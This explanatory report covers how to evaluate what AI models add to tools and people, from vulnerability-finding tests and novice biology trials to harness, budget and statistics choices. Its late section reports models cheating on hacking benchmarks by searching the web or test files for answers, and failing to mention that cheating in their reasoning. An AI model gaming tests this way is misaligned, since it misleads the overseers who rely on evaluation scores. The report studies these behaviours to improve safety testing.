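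*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that these models were told where to look and given hints. A reader also pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw when shown the repaired function. Fort then ran seven of the models on the repaired code, and they wrongly called it faulty in 13 of 19 runs. A model that calls almost everything faulty will also flag the real flaws, so for most of the models the perfect result is little evidence that they can tell faulty code from sound code. Fort describes the results as an upper bound on how well the models would do when searching a whole program.

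Several teams have since tested how much the pointing matters. For the FreeBSD flaw, the results were:

| Test | What the models received | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fort's first test, eight models | The faulty function and some context | 8 of 8 |
| Semgrep, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | The faulty function | 16 of 16 |
| Semgrep, the same two models | The whole file | 2 of 16 |
| David and Gervais, three models | The right files and tools for reading code | 4 of 9 |
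| Fort's scanner, six models | The whole file, with added notes and repeated checks | 13 of 18 |

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) offers the clearest comparison because the models stayed the same. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 always recognised the flaw when given only the faulty function, but made it their main finding in two of 16 runs on the whole file. In seven other runs, Opus mentioned the right function but named a different fault first. Semgrep sells a static analyser, so it has an interest in showing that models need help choosing where to look, but it published the result of every run.

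Semgrep's tests also show that two models can miss different flaws. Given the whole file, Opus mentioned the right function in seven of eight runs for the FreeBSD flaw and in none for the OpenBSD flaw. The open model Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned it in one run for FreeBSD and in all eight for OpenBSD. Pooling their reports would have put both functions on the list, though usually below a false alarm. Two flaws are too few to show whether these models would complement each other on other flaws.

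*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested whether models could find six flaws connected with Mythos. Each model was given the right file or files and three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in one and Kimi K2 in none. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists is for a model from May 2025, so the result is probably weak evidence about Opus 4.7. Kimi K2 had recognised the FreeBSD flaw in Fort's first test, which gave it the function itself.

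These results support the objection, but they also show that flaws are often hard to find even in the right file. One flaw was in a Linux file of only 518 lines, and no model found it in nine attempts. The code looks reasonable by itself, and the fault is visible only to someone who knows how other parts of Linux use the same values. The models usually failed by settling on other suspicious code. They had at most 15 minutes for each stage and couldn't run the program to test their ideas, so a better harness might have helped.

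Fort answered the objection in *System Over Model* with a scanner that doesn't need to be told where to look. For every file in a program, a cheap model writes notes on the file, searches it for faults, and then reviews each finding several times. On the file with the FreeBSD flaw, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly reported no flaw in the repaired version in 17 of 18. GPT-5.4 found it in all three of its runs, compared with two of eight in Semgrep's test.

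The two tests counted success differently, since Semgrep required the flaw to be the model's main finding. AISLE also wrote its scanner after the flaw was public and aimed its instructions at memory errors of that general kind. Even so, the improvement on the repaired code is good evidence that a simple harness can make weak models much more useful.

Scanning a whole codebase removes the need to point the model at the right code, but someone still has to pick out the real flaws from a long list of findings. The FreeBSD scan covered about 35,000 files, so even one false alarm in every hundred files would produce 350 of them. The scan left hundreds of findings after its own checks. Fort's team sorted them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Some were real, including a memory error about 26 years old, but Fort doesn't say how many, or whether the flaw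 Mythos found would have ranked high enough for anyone to examine it.

AISLE's wider record suggests that models other than Mythos can find serious flaws. The company counts more than 200 publicly recorded flaws that it found using widely available models or models derived from open ones. In one release of the encryption software OpenSSL, AISLE received credit for finding five flaws and Anthropic for finding one. The count is the company's own, and it reflects the work of AISLE's security experts as well as its models.

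The case for smaller models is much weaker for the subtler flaws. In Fort's first test, only one of eight models fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, even though they were given the faulty function. In Semgrep's tests, models given the whole file reported the flaw as their main finding in one of 40 runs. David and Gervais also gave models the whole file, and none found the flaw in nine attempts. Fort gives no result for this flaw with the scanner. None of these tests included Mythos, so they can't show how much better it would have done with the same support.

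Fort accepts that Mythos may have a lead in exploiting flaws, and Epoch AI thinks this skill also helps it find them. A model can confirm that a suspected flaw is real by building a working attack, and both curl's maintainers and Cloudflare noticed that Mythos raised few false alarms. Anyone who uses a cheaper model has to get that confirmation from a fuzzer, a stronger model or an expert.

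## Models working with novices and experts

People change how they work when they have a model, whereas a fuzzer runs the same way with or without one. People may stop looking for answers themselves, accept the model's mistakes, or lose time on advice they later reject. Even careful measurements of a person alone and a model alone can therefore poorly predict what they will do together.

### Two standards for a pair

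Researchers judge a pair made up of a person and a model by two standards. Uplift means that the person does better with the model than without it. Full complementarity means that the pair does better than either of them alone. A pair can show uplift even if the person only worsens the model's results, but full complementarity requires each to improve the other's results.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe experiments that used the same design for two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a similar comparison from a 2024 trial in which physicians diagnosed cases with or without GPT-4. The scores, in percent, were:

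| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Compared with the person | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |
| Medical diagnosis | 74 | 92 | 76 | +2 | −16 |

In most experiments of this kind, the person sees the AI system's answer and then makes the final decision, so the result depends on how well the person can tell when to trust it. People judging hotel reviews would have scored 73% if they had always accepted the system's answer, and 64% if they had tossed a coin to choose between its answer and their own. They scored 69%, so they had some idea of when to trust the system, but would have done better never to overrule it. In the bird task, a coin toss would have scored 77%, and people scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the system at a task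 are also better at telling which of its answers are wrong.

People can over-rely on a model by accepting its wrong answers or under-rely on it by rejecting its right ones. The model scored 92% alone, but the physicians using it gained only two points, which could easily be due to chance. They may have kept to their own diagnoses when the model's were better, or asked it less useful questions than the researchers did.

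Uplift can understate what a model makes possible if the person could hand the task to the model and copy out the answer. In that case, the model's standalone score is a better guide. But a model can't do laboratory work without a person or a robot, so it has no standalone score for that work, and only a trial with people can show how much it helps them.

### What hundreds of experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each difference in standard deviations to compare results from different tasks. On average, people working with AI systems did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the person alone or the system alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

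The average combines two very different kinds of case. When people were better than the AI system, adding the system improved their performance by 0.46, but when the system was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54.

Results also depended on the task. Pairs lost 0.27 when they chose among fixed options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain could be due to chance, since only 34 results involved creating something, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work the person supplies the idea while the system fills in the routine parts. Only three experiments had divided a task between person and system in advance, and their average gain was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

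Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI that can't hold a conversation or write a program. The review also required a score for the person alone and the system alone, which ruled out tasks that one of them couldn't do without the other. A model might help most with those tasks.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their review for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. For *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

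The similar pattern suggests the problem isn't confined to older systems. The loss looks larger than the 0.23 in the earlier review, but the two intervals overlap. Only 171 of the results, fewer than one in ten, came from experiments that also tested the model alone. The rest can show whether people did better with the model's help, but not whether adding a person improved on what the model did alone.

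Pairs did better by both standards when the person and the model handled different parts of the job. They also showed more uplift when the model explained its answers, which had made no clear difference in the 2024 review. The studies being compared differed in many other ways, so these results don't prove that dividing the work or adding explanations caused the improvement. Both reviews averaged over very different tasks and people, and the results varied so much that neither average is a good forecast for a particular pair.

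### Novices answering biology questions

Two trials published in February 2026 tested whether models help novices with biology that someone could misuse. Both used models from mid-2025, but one took place on computers and the other in a laboratory, and their results were very different.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave eight sets of difficult questions and computer tasks to people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some could use several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The control group could search the internet but not use AI.

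The models raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 3.4-fold. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, is a ratio of odds, not a ratio of accuracies.

The study was only partly randomised. Most of the 47 participants with science backgrounds and programming experience worked on a single task, in a randomly assigned group. The other ten, who had no science background, alternated between working with and without models. Everyone knew whether they were working with models, and people who expected the models to help may have tried harder when they had them.

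Novices with models averaged 27.7% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts. Novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The comparison shows that a model can make up for missing knowledge on such tests, but not that a novice with a model would match an expert with one.

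The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% alone, while novices using them averaged 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so part of the gap is probably due to novices relying on the models too little. About 83% of novices with models tried to verify the answers, but this helps only if they can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Novices with models scored about 45% on answers they said they were completely sure of.

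Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online. Zhang, Knight and colleagues therefore stopped collecting data on that test early, but the leaked questions might still have contributed to the novices' lead, so the result is not a clear example of full complementarity.

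The models also made no clear difference on a long virology task, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Everyone had received the research paper that contained the key information, so the models would be less useful if they mainly help people find information.

### Novices in a laboratory

For the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks that represent skills needed to produce a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models, with some of the developers' safeguards switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The people assessing the samples didn't know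 which group had produced them.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that models would make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with slight harm, no effect or a substantial benefit. They had expected 19% of the control group and 40% of the group with models to finish the core tasks. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

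The models looked more helpful when judged by partial progress. Participants with access to them were ahead of those without at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the exception was the end of one of the hardest tasks. A trial that counts only finished work can miss this help, which might have led to more successes if participants had had more time.

These results were much weaker than one might expect from the models' test scores. A leading model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems, but an expert can follow its advice in ways a novice can't. Some of the necessary skills are practical, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging by eye whether they are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn such skills better by watching someone than by reading instructions.

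People who exchanged more text with the models were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% never showed a model a picture of their work. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, but some may have needed more practice to get useful answers.

Bad advice was another large part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for one task. The task began with choosing materials and a method, which needed only a computer, and ended with hands-on work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as choosing correctly, because the right materials were among those they requested. But only 29 had a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

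This changes how much of the failure can be due to poor laboratory skills. Twelve successes is a rate of 21% among 56 people, but 41% among 29. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who made workable plans may also have been better at the practical work.

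Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A new trial could therefore find more uplift, but better answers in a standalone test wouldn't show how many novices could put them into practice. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. By the time such a trial ends, the models it tested are no longer the latest.

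### What experts gain

An expert may gain more from a model than a novice, because the expert can recognise bad advice and supply steps the model lacks. But an expert also needs less help. In a 2024 trial, OpenAI had 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students answer questions about biological threats. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the trial is only weak evidence that experts benefit more.

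Most other evidence on experts comes from software. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial for METR that randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. The developers knew their projects well and mostly worked with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still thought it had made them about 20% faster, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

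Models have improved so much that the result is now mainly of historical interest, but it still shows that experts can be badly wrong about how much a model helps them. The interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the direction of the effect was clearer than its size.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. Over more than 800 tasks, AI cut working time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The uncertainty intervals for both estimates extended to a 9% slowdown, but METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than estimated.

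By then, many developers were unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they left out tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore missed some of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from joining. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

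Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's own estimates, which were wrong in the first trial. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group. They may have been more cautious because they knew how wrong the developers had been in 2025.

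METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, so that participants can't hold back tasks that suit AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster, and randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This measures how much the newer model adds for people who already have the older one, not how much either model would help someone working without AI.

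Faster coding doesn't always lead a company to produce more software, because someone still has to check the code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Developers wrote code faster, but part of the gain was lost before the software was finished. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers made more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. Because the firms chose when to adopt the tools, the study is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial. But it suggests that the time experts have for checking can limit what they and the model produce together. A test that ends when the code passes its automatic checks would not detect this limit.

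### An imperfect model as a second check

A model that fails a test when used alone might still make people safer if it flags what they overlook. Radpour (2026) makes this argument in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* about a test of whether models can identify laboratory hazards. The test's creators considered models unsafe to use because none scored above 70%. Radpour objects that this treats the model as a replacement for the researcher, when it could be an extra check on a researcher who gets tired, loses concentration or grows used to a danger.

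Suppose a researcher detects 80% of hazards and a model detects 70%. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 6%, while the researcher alone would miss 20%. Radpour expects their misses to be largely unrelated, because a model doesn't get tired, and cites a medical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

This calculation assumes that the researcher remains as careful as before. Radpour acknowledges that people may defer to a model's mistakes, so that both fail together. The researcher in the example might always act on the model's warnings but become less careful when it gives none. The pair would then miss more hazards than the researcher alone only if the researcher caught less than 33% of the hazards the model missed, down from 80%.

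An experiment with an older kind of AI shows how much a model can affect people's judgment. AI Frontiers describes how 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. In some cases they also saw an AI system's estimate of the patient's risk of needing emergency care. Compared with having no AI, participants were 53% to 67% better at distinguishing emergencies from other cases when the AI's predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% means participants could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger fall means they were more worried about patients who were not in danger than about those who were.

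The system struggled with some cases that the nurses found easy on their own, but when the nurses saw its misleading predictions for those cases, they got them wrong too. Separate tests of the nurses and the system would have missed this effect and made the two look complementary. Marking the relevant measurements on the patient's chart did little to prevent the errors. The researchers conclude that the predictions changed how the nurses judged the patients, and that the nurses hadn't simply left the decision to the system.

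The harm in practice would depend on how often the system is badly wrong. If every prediction were either very accurate or very misleading, and the gains and losses were each in the middle of their ranges, they would cancel out when about 36% of predictions were misleading. A system that misled less often would help on average, but it could still make a rare mistake that kills a patient. Almost all the participants were students rating old cases, so experienced nurses with a patient in front of them might notice more of the system's mistakes.

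The nurses saw the prediction while they were still forming a judgement, whereas Radpour's argument works best if the researcher looks for hazards first and consults the model afterwards. That order would keep the two searches separate, though the researcher might still search less carefully knowing that a second check was coming. Radpour regards false alarms as a minor nuisance compared with a missed hazard, but people who receive too many may start to ignore real warnings too.

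## How to test a combination

To find out what a model adds to a tool or a person, evaluators have to test them together and separately on the same tasks. They can't test every combination, so they first have to choose which tools and people to include.

### Choosing what to combine

Evaluators can use the threat model to choose which tools to test, excluding those the attacker couldn't get or use and including those any such attacker would have. They can then break the attack into stages and look for the ones that hold the attacker back, because help with a stage that was already easy can't change the risk much.

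Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) developed a way to do this for hacking in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. Using records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, they chose seven common types of attack and divided each into seven stages, from scouting the target to stealing data or doing damage. To find the costly stages, they picked thirteen serious past attacks and asked ten of Google's security experts what a typical colleague would need to repeat them without AI. They converted the estimates into dollars and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

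Preparing the attack software took 36% of the resources on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks. Scouting took 19% and was a bottleneck in seven. Installing malicious software on the victim's machine took only 3%.

A tool that helps with one stage can save at most that stage's share of the cost. Making preparation free would cut the average cost by 36%, while making installation free would cut it by 3%. If preparation were free, scouting would make up about 30% of the remaining cost, so evaluators would need to examine scouting next.

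The estimates are for an expert at Google, though. A novice might never get past a stage that an expert finishes in an afternoon, so the limiting step of an attack can depend on the attacker. Test runs can help identify that step because they show where most attempts stop.

Evaluators then look for aids that might help with each limiting step. A model that loses track of its progress might need a harness that records that progress. One that can't get an attack to work might need a debugger or an experienced programmer. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues recommend measuring how much time the model saves on the step compared with people and with tools that don't use AI.

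Some aids help only when others are present, as in the earlier example of a chain with two weak steps. Five aids make 32 combinations, but evaluators can learn most of what they need from seven: all five aids, none, and each set of four. If removing either of two aids makes no difference, each may make up for the loss of the other, so a test without both is also useful.

### The four conditions

The basic test has four conditions: neither the tool nor the model, the tool alone, the model alone, and both. The first condition identifies tasks that need neither, such as collecting trade records, which a simple script did almost perfectly. When the model works with a person, the person takes the tool's place. Different people have to work in each condition, because people learn from their first attempt.

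Every condition needs the same tasks, starting information and grading. Budgets are harder to match. A model and a fuzzer together use the model's tokens and the fuzzer's computing time, so they might beat the fuzzer alone simply because they cost more to run. A second baseline, with the combined budget spent entirely on fuzzing, would test this. This baseline matters most when the threat model describes an attacker with little money. For a rich attacker, it makes more sense to give each part as large a budget as it can use.

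Equal token limits can also bias a comparison. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that changing the harness changed token use per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while success rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 percentage points. A tight limit would have made the wasteful harnesses look much less capable than they were.

Each task also needs several runs. A combination that succeeds 45% of the time will fail all five of five runs about one time in twenty, and ruling out a success rate of 5% takes about 60 straight failures. METR (2024) recommends repeating the tests until the whole 95% confidence interval lies below the danger threshold, with a correction for stopping as soon as the result looks good. Evaluators who don't want to run more tests should treat the model as above the threshold.

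It also helps to write down the predictions and the planned analysis before collecting data, so that nobody can later present a surprising result as the expected one. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) did this for a test of five models in three harnesses on general office and research tasks. One prediction was that harnesses would matter less for stronger models, but Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap on the harder tasks, 28 points between its best and worst harness.

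### From raw counts to a conclusion

Suppose evaluators want to know what a model adds to a fuzzer. They take 40 known flaws and run each condition five times on every flaw, which makes 200 runs per condition. With neither the model nor the fuzzer, they just open the sample files that came with the program. The invented results below give the number of successful runs:

| Kind of flaw | Flaws | Neither | Fuzzer alone | Model alone | Both |
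|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Easy for a fuzzer | 14 | 0 | 70 | 28 | 70 |
| Behind a precise check | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Never found | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 90 | 58 | 130 |
| Score | | 10% | 45% | 29% | 65% |

The baseline is 45%, so the model adds 65 − 45 = 20 points. The interaction is 65 − 29 − 45 + 10 = 1 point.

The next step is to estimate how uncertain these numbers are. Five runs on one flaw provide little information about other flaws, so the 200 runs aren't 200 independent pieces of evidence. Starace handled this with a clustered bootstrap. A computer draws tasks at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result from all the runs on the drawn tasks. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. To compare conditions, the computer has to use the same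 tasks for every condition in each draw.

A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. It assumes that flaws of the same kind all gave the same result, so adding the model raised the success rate by 80 points on each of ten flaws and did not change it on the other thirty. The standard deviation of these 40 differences is 35 points. Dividing by √40 gives a standard error of 5.5 points, and going about two standard errors either side of the mean gives an interval from 9 to 31 points. The same method gives −11 to 13 points for the interaction and 51% to 79% for the combined score. Treating all 200 runs as independent would have made the interval for the combined score about half as wide.

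The average interaction is close to zero because two opposite effects nearly cancel. On the 14 flaws that suit the fuzzer, the interaction is −40 points because the model only repeats what the fuzzer can do. On the ten flaws behind a precise check, it is +60 points. Evaluators should therefore report results by type of task as well as overall, since the average alone could wrongly suggest that the model and the fuzzer work independently.

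Suppose the developer had promised stronger safeguards if an attacker with ordinary tools could find half of these flaws. The model alone finds 29%. The model and the fuzzer together find 65%, and even the bottom of the interval is just above half, so the developer should add the safeguards. The model shouldn't get credit for the full 65%, because attackers could already find 45% without it. The other 20 points all come from flaws that the fuzzer never found.

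More runs on the same flaws would barely narrow these intervals, because most of the uncertainty comes from which flaws are in the test. Doubling the number of flaws would narrow them by about 30%. Similarly, Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a ranking of models across many kinds of work from 0.44 to 0.75.

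### A common harness or the strongest one

Evaluators who want to compare models should run them with the same harness and limits. UK AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens in one series of hacking tests so it could compare results, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. The limit lets UK AISI measure progress over time, but the results don't show the most each model can do.

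A ranking of models tested in the same harness may not hold in another. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore recommend either keeping the harness fixed and describing it fully, or running every model in several harnesses and reporting how much each factor matters.

A safety decision usually depends on whether anyone covered by the threat model could cause the harm. Attackers can try many harnesses and keep the one that works, so evaluators need to find the strongest harness they can and use its score to estimate the most the model can do. If a simple, common harness already takes the model over the threshold, they can stop searching. If it doesn't, they need to try stronger harnesses before they can conclude much from the result.

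Testers need to use the strongest harness that the attacker could plausibly have. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* suggests matching the effort to the skills, knowledge and computing power of different attackers. A test with a harness that took a team of specialists six months to build shows little about what a lone novice could do, unless someone publishes the harness.

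Evaluators can't assume that the best-known harness is the strongest. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two commercial harnesses with METR's own general-purpose ones. It measured the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code did better than a very simple METR harness in 50.7% of samples with Claude Opus 4.5. With GPT-5, Codex did better in only 14.5% of samples than a more elaborate METR harness, which compares several possible actions before each step. Neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond, probably because Codex was designed for people who check in as the model works.

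Searching for the strongest harness can also overstate what the combination can do. Suppose ten harnesses are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of solving any given task. If evaluators run each one once on 40 tasks, the best of the ten will score about 62% on average, by luck alone. They should therefore choose the harness on one set of tasks and report its score on another.

### How hard to try

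METR proposed a procedure in 2024 for testing whether a model could do dangerous work without human help. A team uses practice tasks to improve the prompts and harness and to train the model further. It then tests the improved system on separate tasks. The team has improved the system enough if another team couldn't quickly and predictably raise the score.

Someone also reads the transcripts of failed runs to check that the failures came from the model's own limits and not from a fault in the task, the grading or the harness. In its later comparison of harnesses, METR found that the grader had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

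Before comparing the score with a threshold, METR would adjust it for improvements that people might make later. The adjustment should be larger if the developer plans to release the model's weights, because anyone could then train the model further. This is sensible, but nobody can be sure how large the adjustment should be.

UK AISI uses a checklist with many of the same steps. Its researchers set a baseline, run a small pilot, keep test answers out of the practice material and fix obvious failures. They also record the methods that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them. The institute says good elicitation can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times the computing power.

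METR's procedure covers AI systems that act alone, so it leaves out an important combination, that of a model and the people it advises. METR says the procedure would miss a model whose advice helps many more people create a pandemic. Testing for that requires a trial with people.

The token budget needs as much attention as the harness. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that evaluators should report a curve of the score against the budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is only a lower bound. When the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking task that the strongest models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14. No model finished UK AISI's 20-hour simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

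Small token budgets cut off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for risk. Small budgets also make progress look smaller than it is, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. But more tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, probably because it had no good way to check its answers. METR saw almost no change when it raised the limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens.

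UK AISI describes another way to choose a token budget, proposed by the security company Irregular. Evaluators divide the cost of all attempts by the number of successes and look for the budget where this is lowest. The model rarely succeeds if the budget is too small, and a budget that is too large wastes money on attempts that have already gone wrong. This method works well for estimating what an attack would cost, but less well for finding the most the model can do, because a government or rich criminal group might be willing to pay more than the lowest cost per success.

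### False readings

A faulty test can make a combination look worse than it is. In Starace's experiment, a software fault stopped many runs of Claude Opus 4.7 in the two more elaborate harnesses. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst harness was 14 points when those runs were counted as failures and 28 when they were left out. On the easier tasks, the gap fell from 13 points to 3 when they were left out. Leaving out the stopped runs can also bias the result if they were mostly on hard tasks, so evaluators should report both figures.

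Cheating has the opposite effect. A model with tools can often look up the answer to a puzzle or search the test computer for it, which a model without tools can't do. The combined score then rises while the other three stay the same, so cheating looks the same as a model and a tool working well together.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. They gave 22 models the same 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from Cybench, the set of hacking tasks, in a harness with a command line and web search. Each run could last up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps. Every model tried every puzzle once with no instruction about cheating, once after being told to solve it legitimately, and once after being warned that cheating meant automatic failure. This made 1,518 runs, of which the researchers excluded 23 because one model had barely attempted the tasks.

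The researchers checked each run for cheating, which they defined as searching the web for the solution or looking for the answer in the test's own files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcript first. A simpler program then searched for suspicious commands and web searches, because Sonnet tended to miss them in long transcripts. Sonnet reviewed any disagreements, and a person settled those that remained.

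Without an instruction, the models cheated in 78 of their 210 passes (37.1%), and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The average score was 41.5% counting every pass and 26.1% counting only passes without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles, 11 of them with signs of cheating.

The models may have been able to solve more than 26.1% of the puzzles without cheating, because a pass counted as cheating if the model had searched for the solution, even if it could have solved the puzzle anyway. With the strict warning, cheating fell to 5.9% of passes and the clean score rose to 34.4%. Opus 4.8's clean passes rose from 8 to 14, and to 20 with the milder instruction. Cheating therefore probably raised the average score by closer to 7 points than 15. Each model tried each puzzle only once per instruction, so differences of four puzzles or fewer between individual results could be luck.

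CAISI had earlier found successful cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench runs. The corresponding figure from Kouremetis and colleagues is about 15% of all runs without an instruction. Their figure is higher partly because they counted any search for a solution, while CAISI reported a minimum for runs that succeeded because of cheating.

Real hackers use the web, so UK AISI gives models internet access in some tests. But searching the web during a test built on old puzzles is cheating, because the model can find published solutions, and a hacker breaking into a particular company would have no published guide to follow. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by using unpublished tasks and keeping the answers on a machine that the model can't reach.

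Warnings alone don't prevent cheating. With the strict warning, eight models still had at least one pass that involved cheating, and searches of the test's own files became slightly more common. Asking the model about its cheating doesn't work well either. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. UK AISI uses another model to flag suspicious runs and has people read transcripts.

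Sometimes a model cheats so often that the test gives no useful answer. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and at more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR didn't consider any of these numbers reliable. For a safety decision, this means the evaluators haven't ruled out the higher figure.

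### Is it practical?

There are too many combinations to test them all, and new tools appear every week. To make a safety decision, evaluators need a good estimate of what the strongest realistic combination can do. Most new tools do the same job as an old one, so evaluators can retest when a tool makes easier a step that was still holding attackers back. They can still miss a combination that nobody has thought of, which is a reason to leave a margin below the threshold.

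Some combinations cost much more to test than others. UK AISI paid an average of $10 for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, the 400 runs that include a model in the fuzzer example would cost $4,000, plus the fuzzer's computing time. Building a strong harness costs more because it takes skilled people. METR designed its procedure for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars, a small budget compared with the cost of training a leading model. Trials with people are expensive and slow, so it makes sense to save them for threats where cheaper tests suggest that the model could make a difference.

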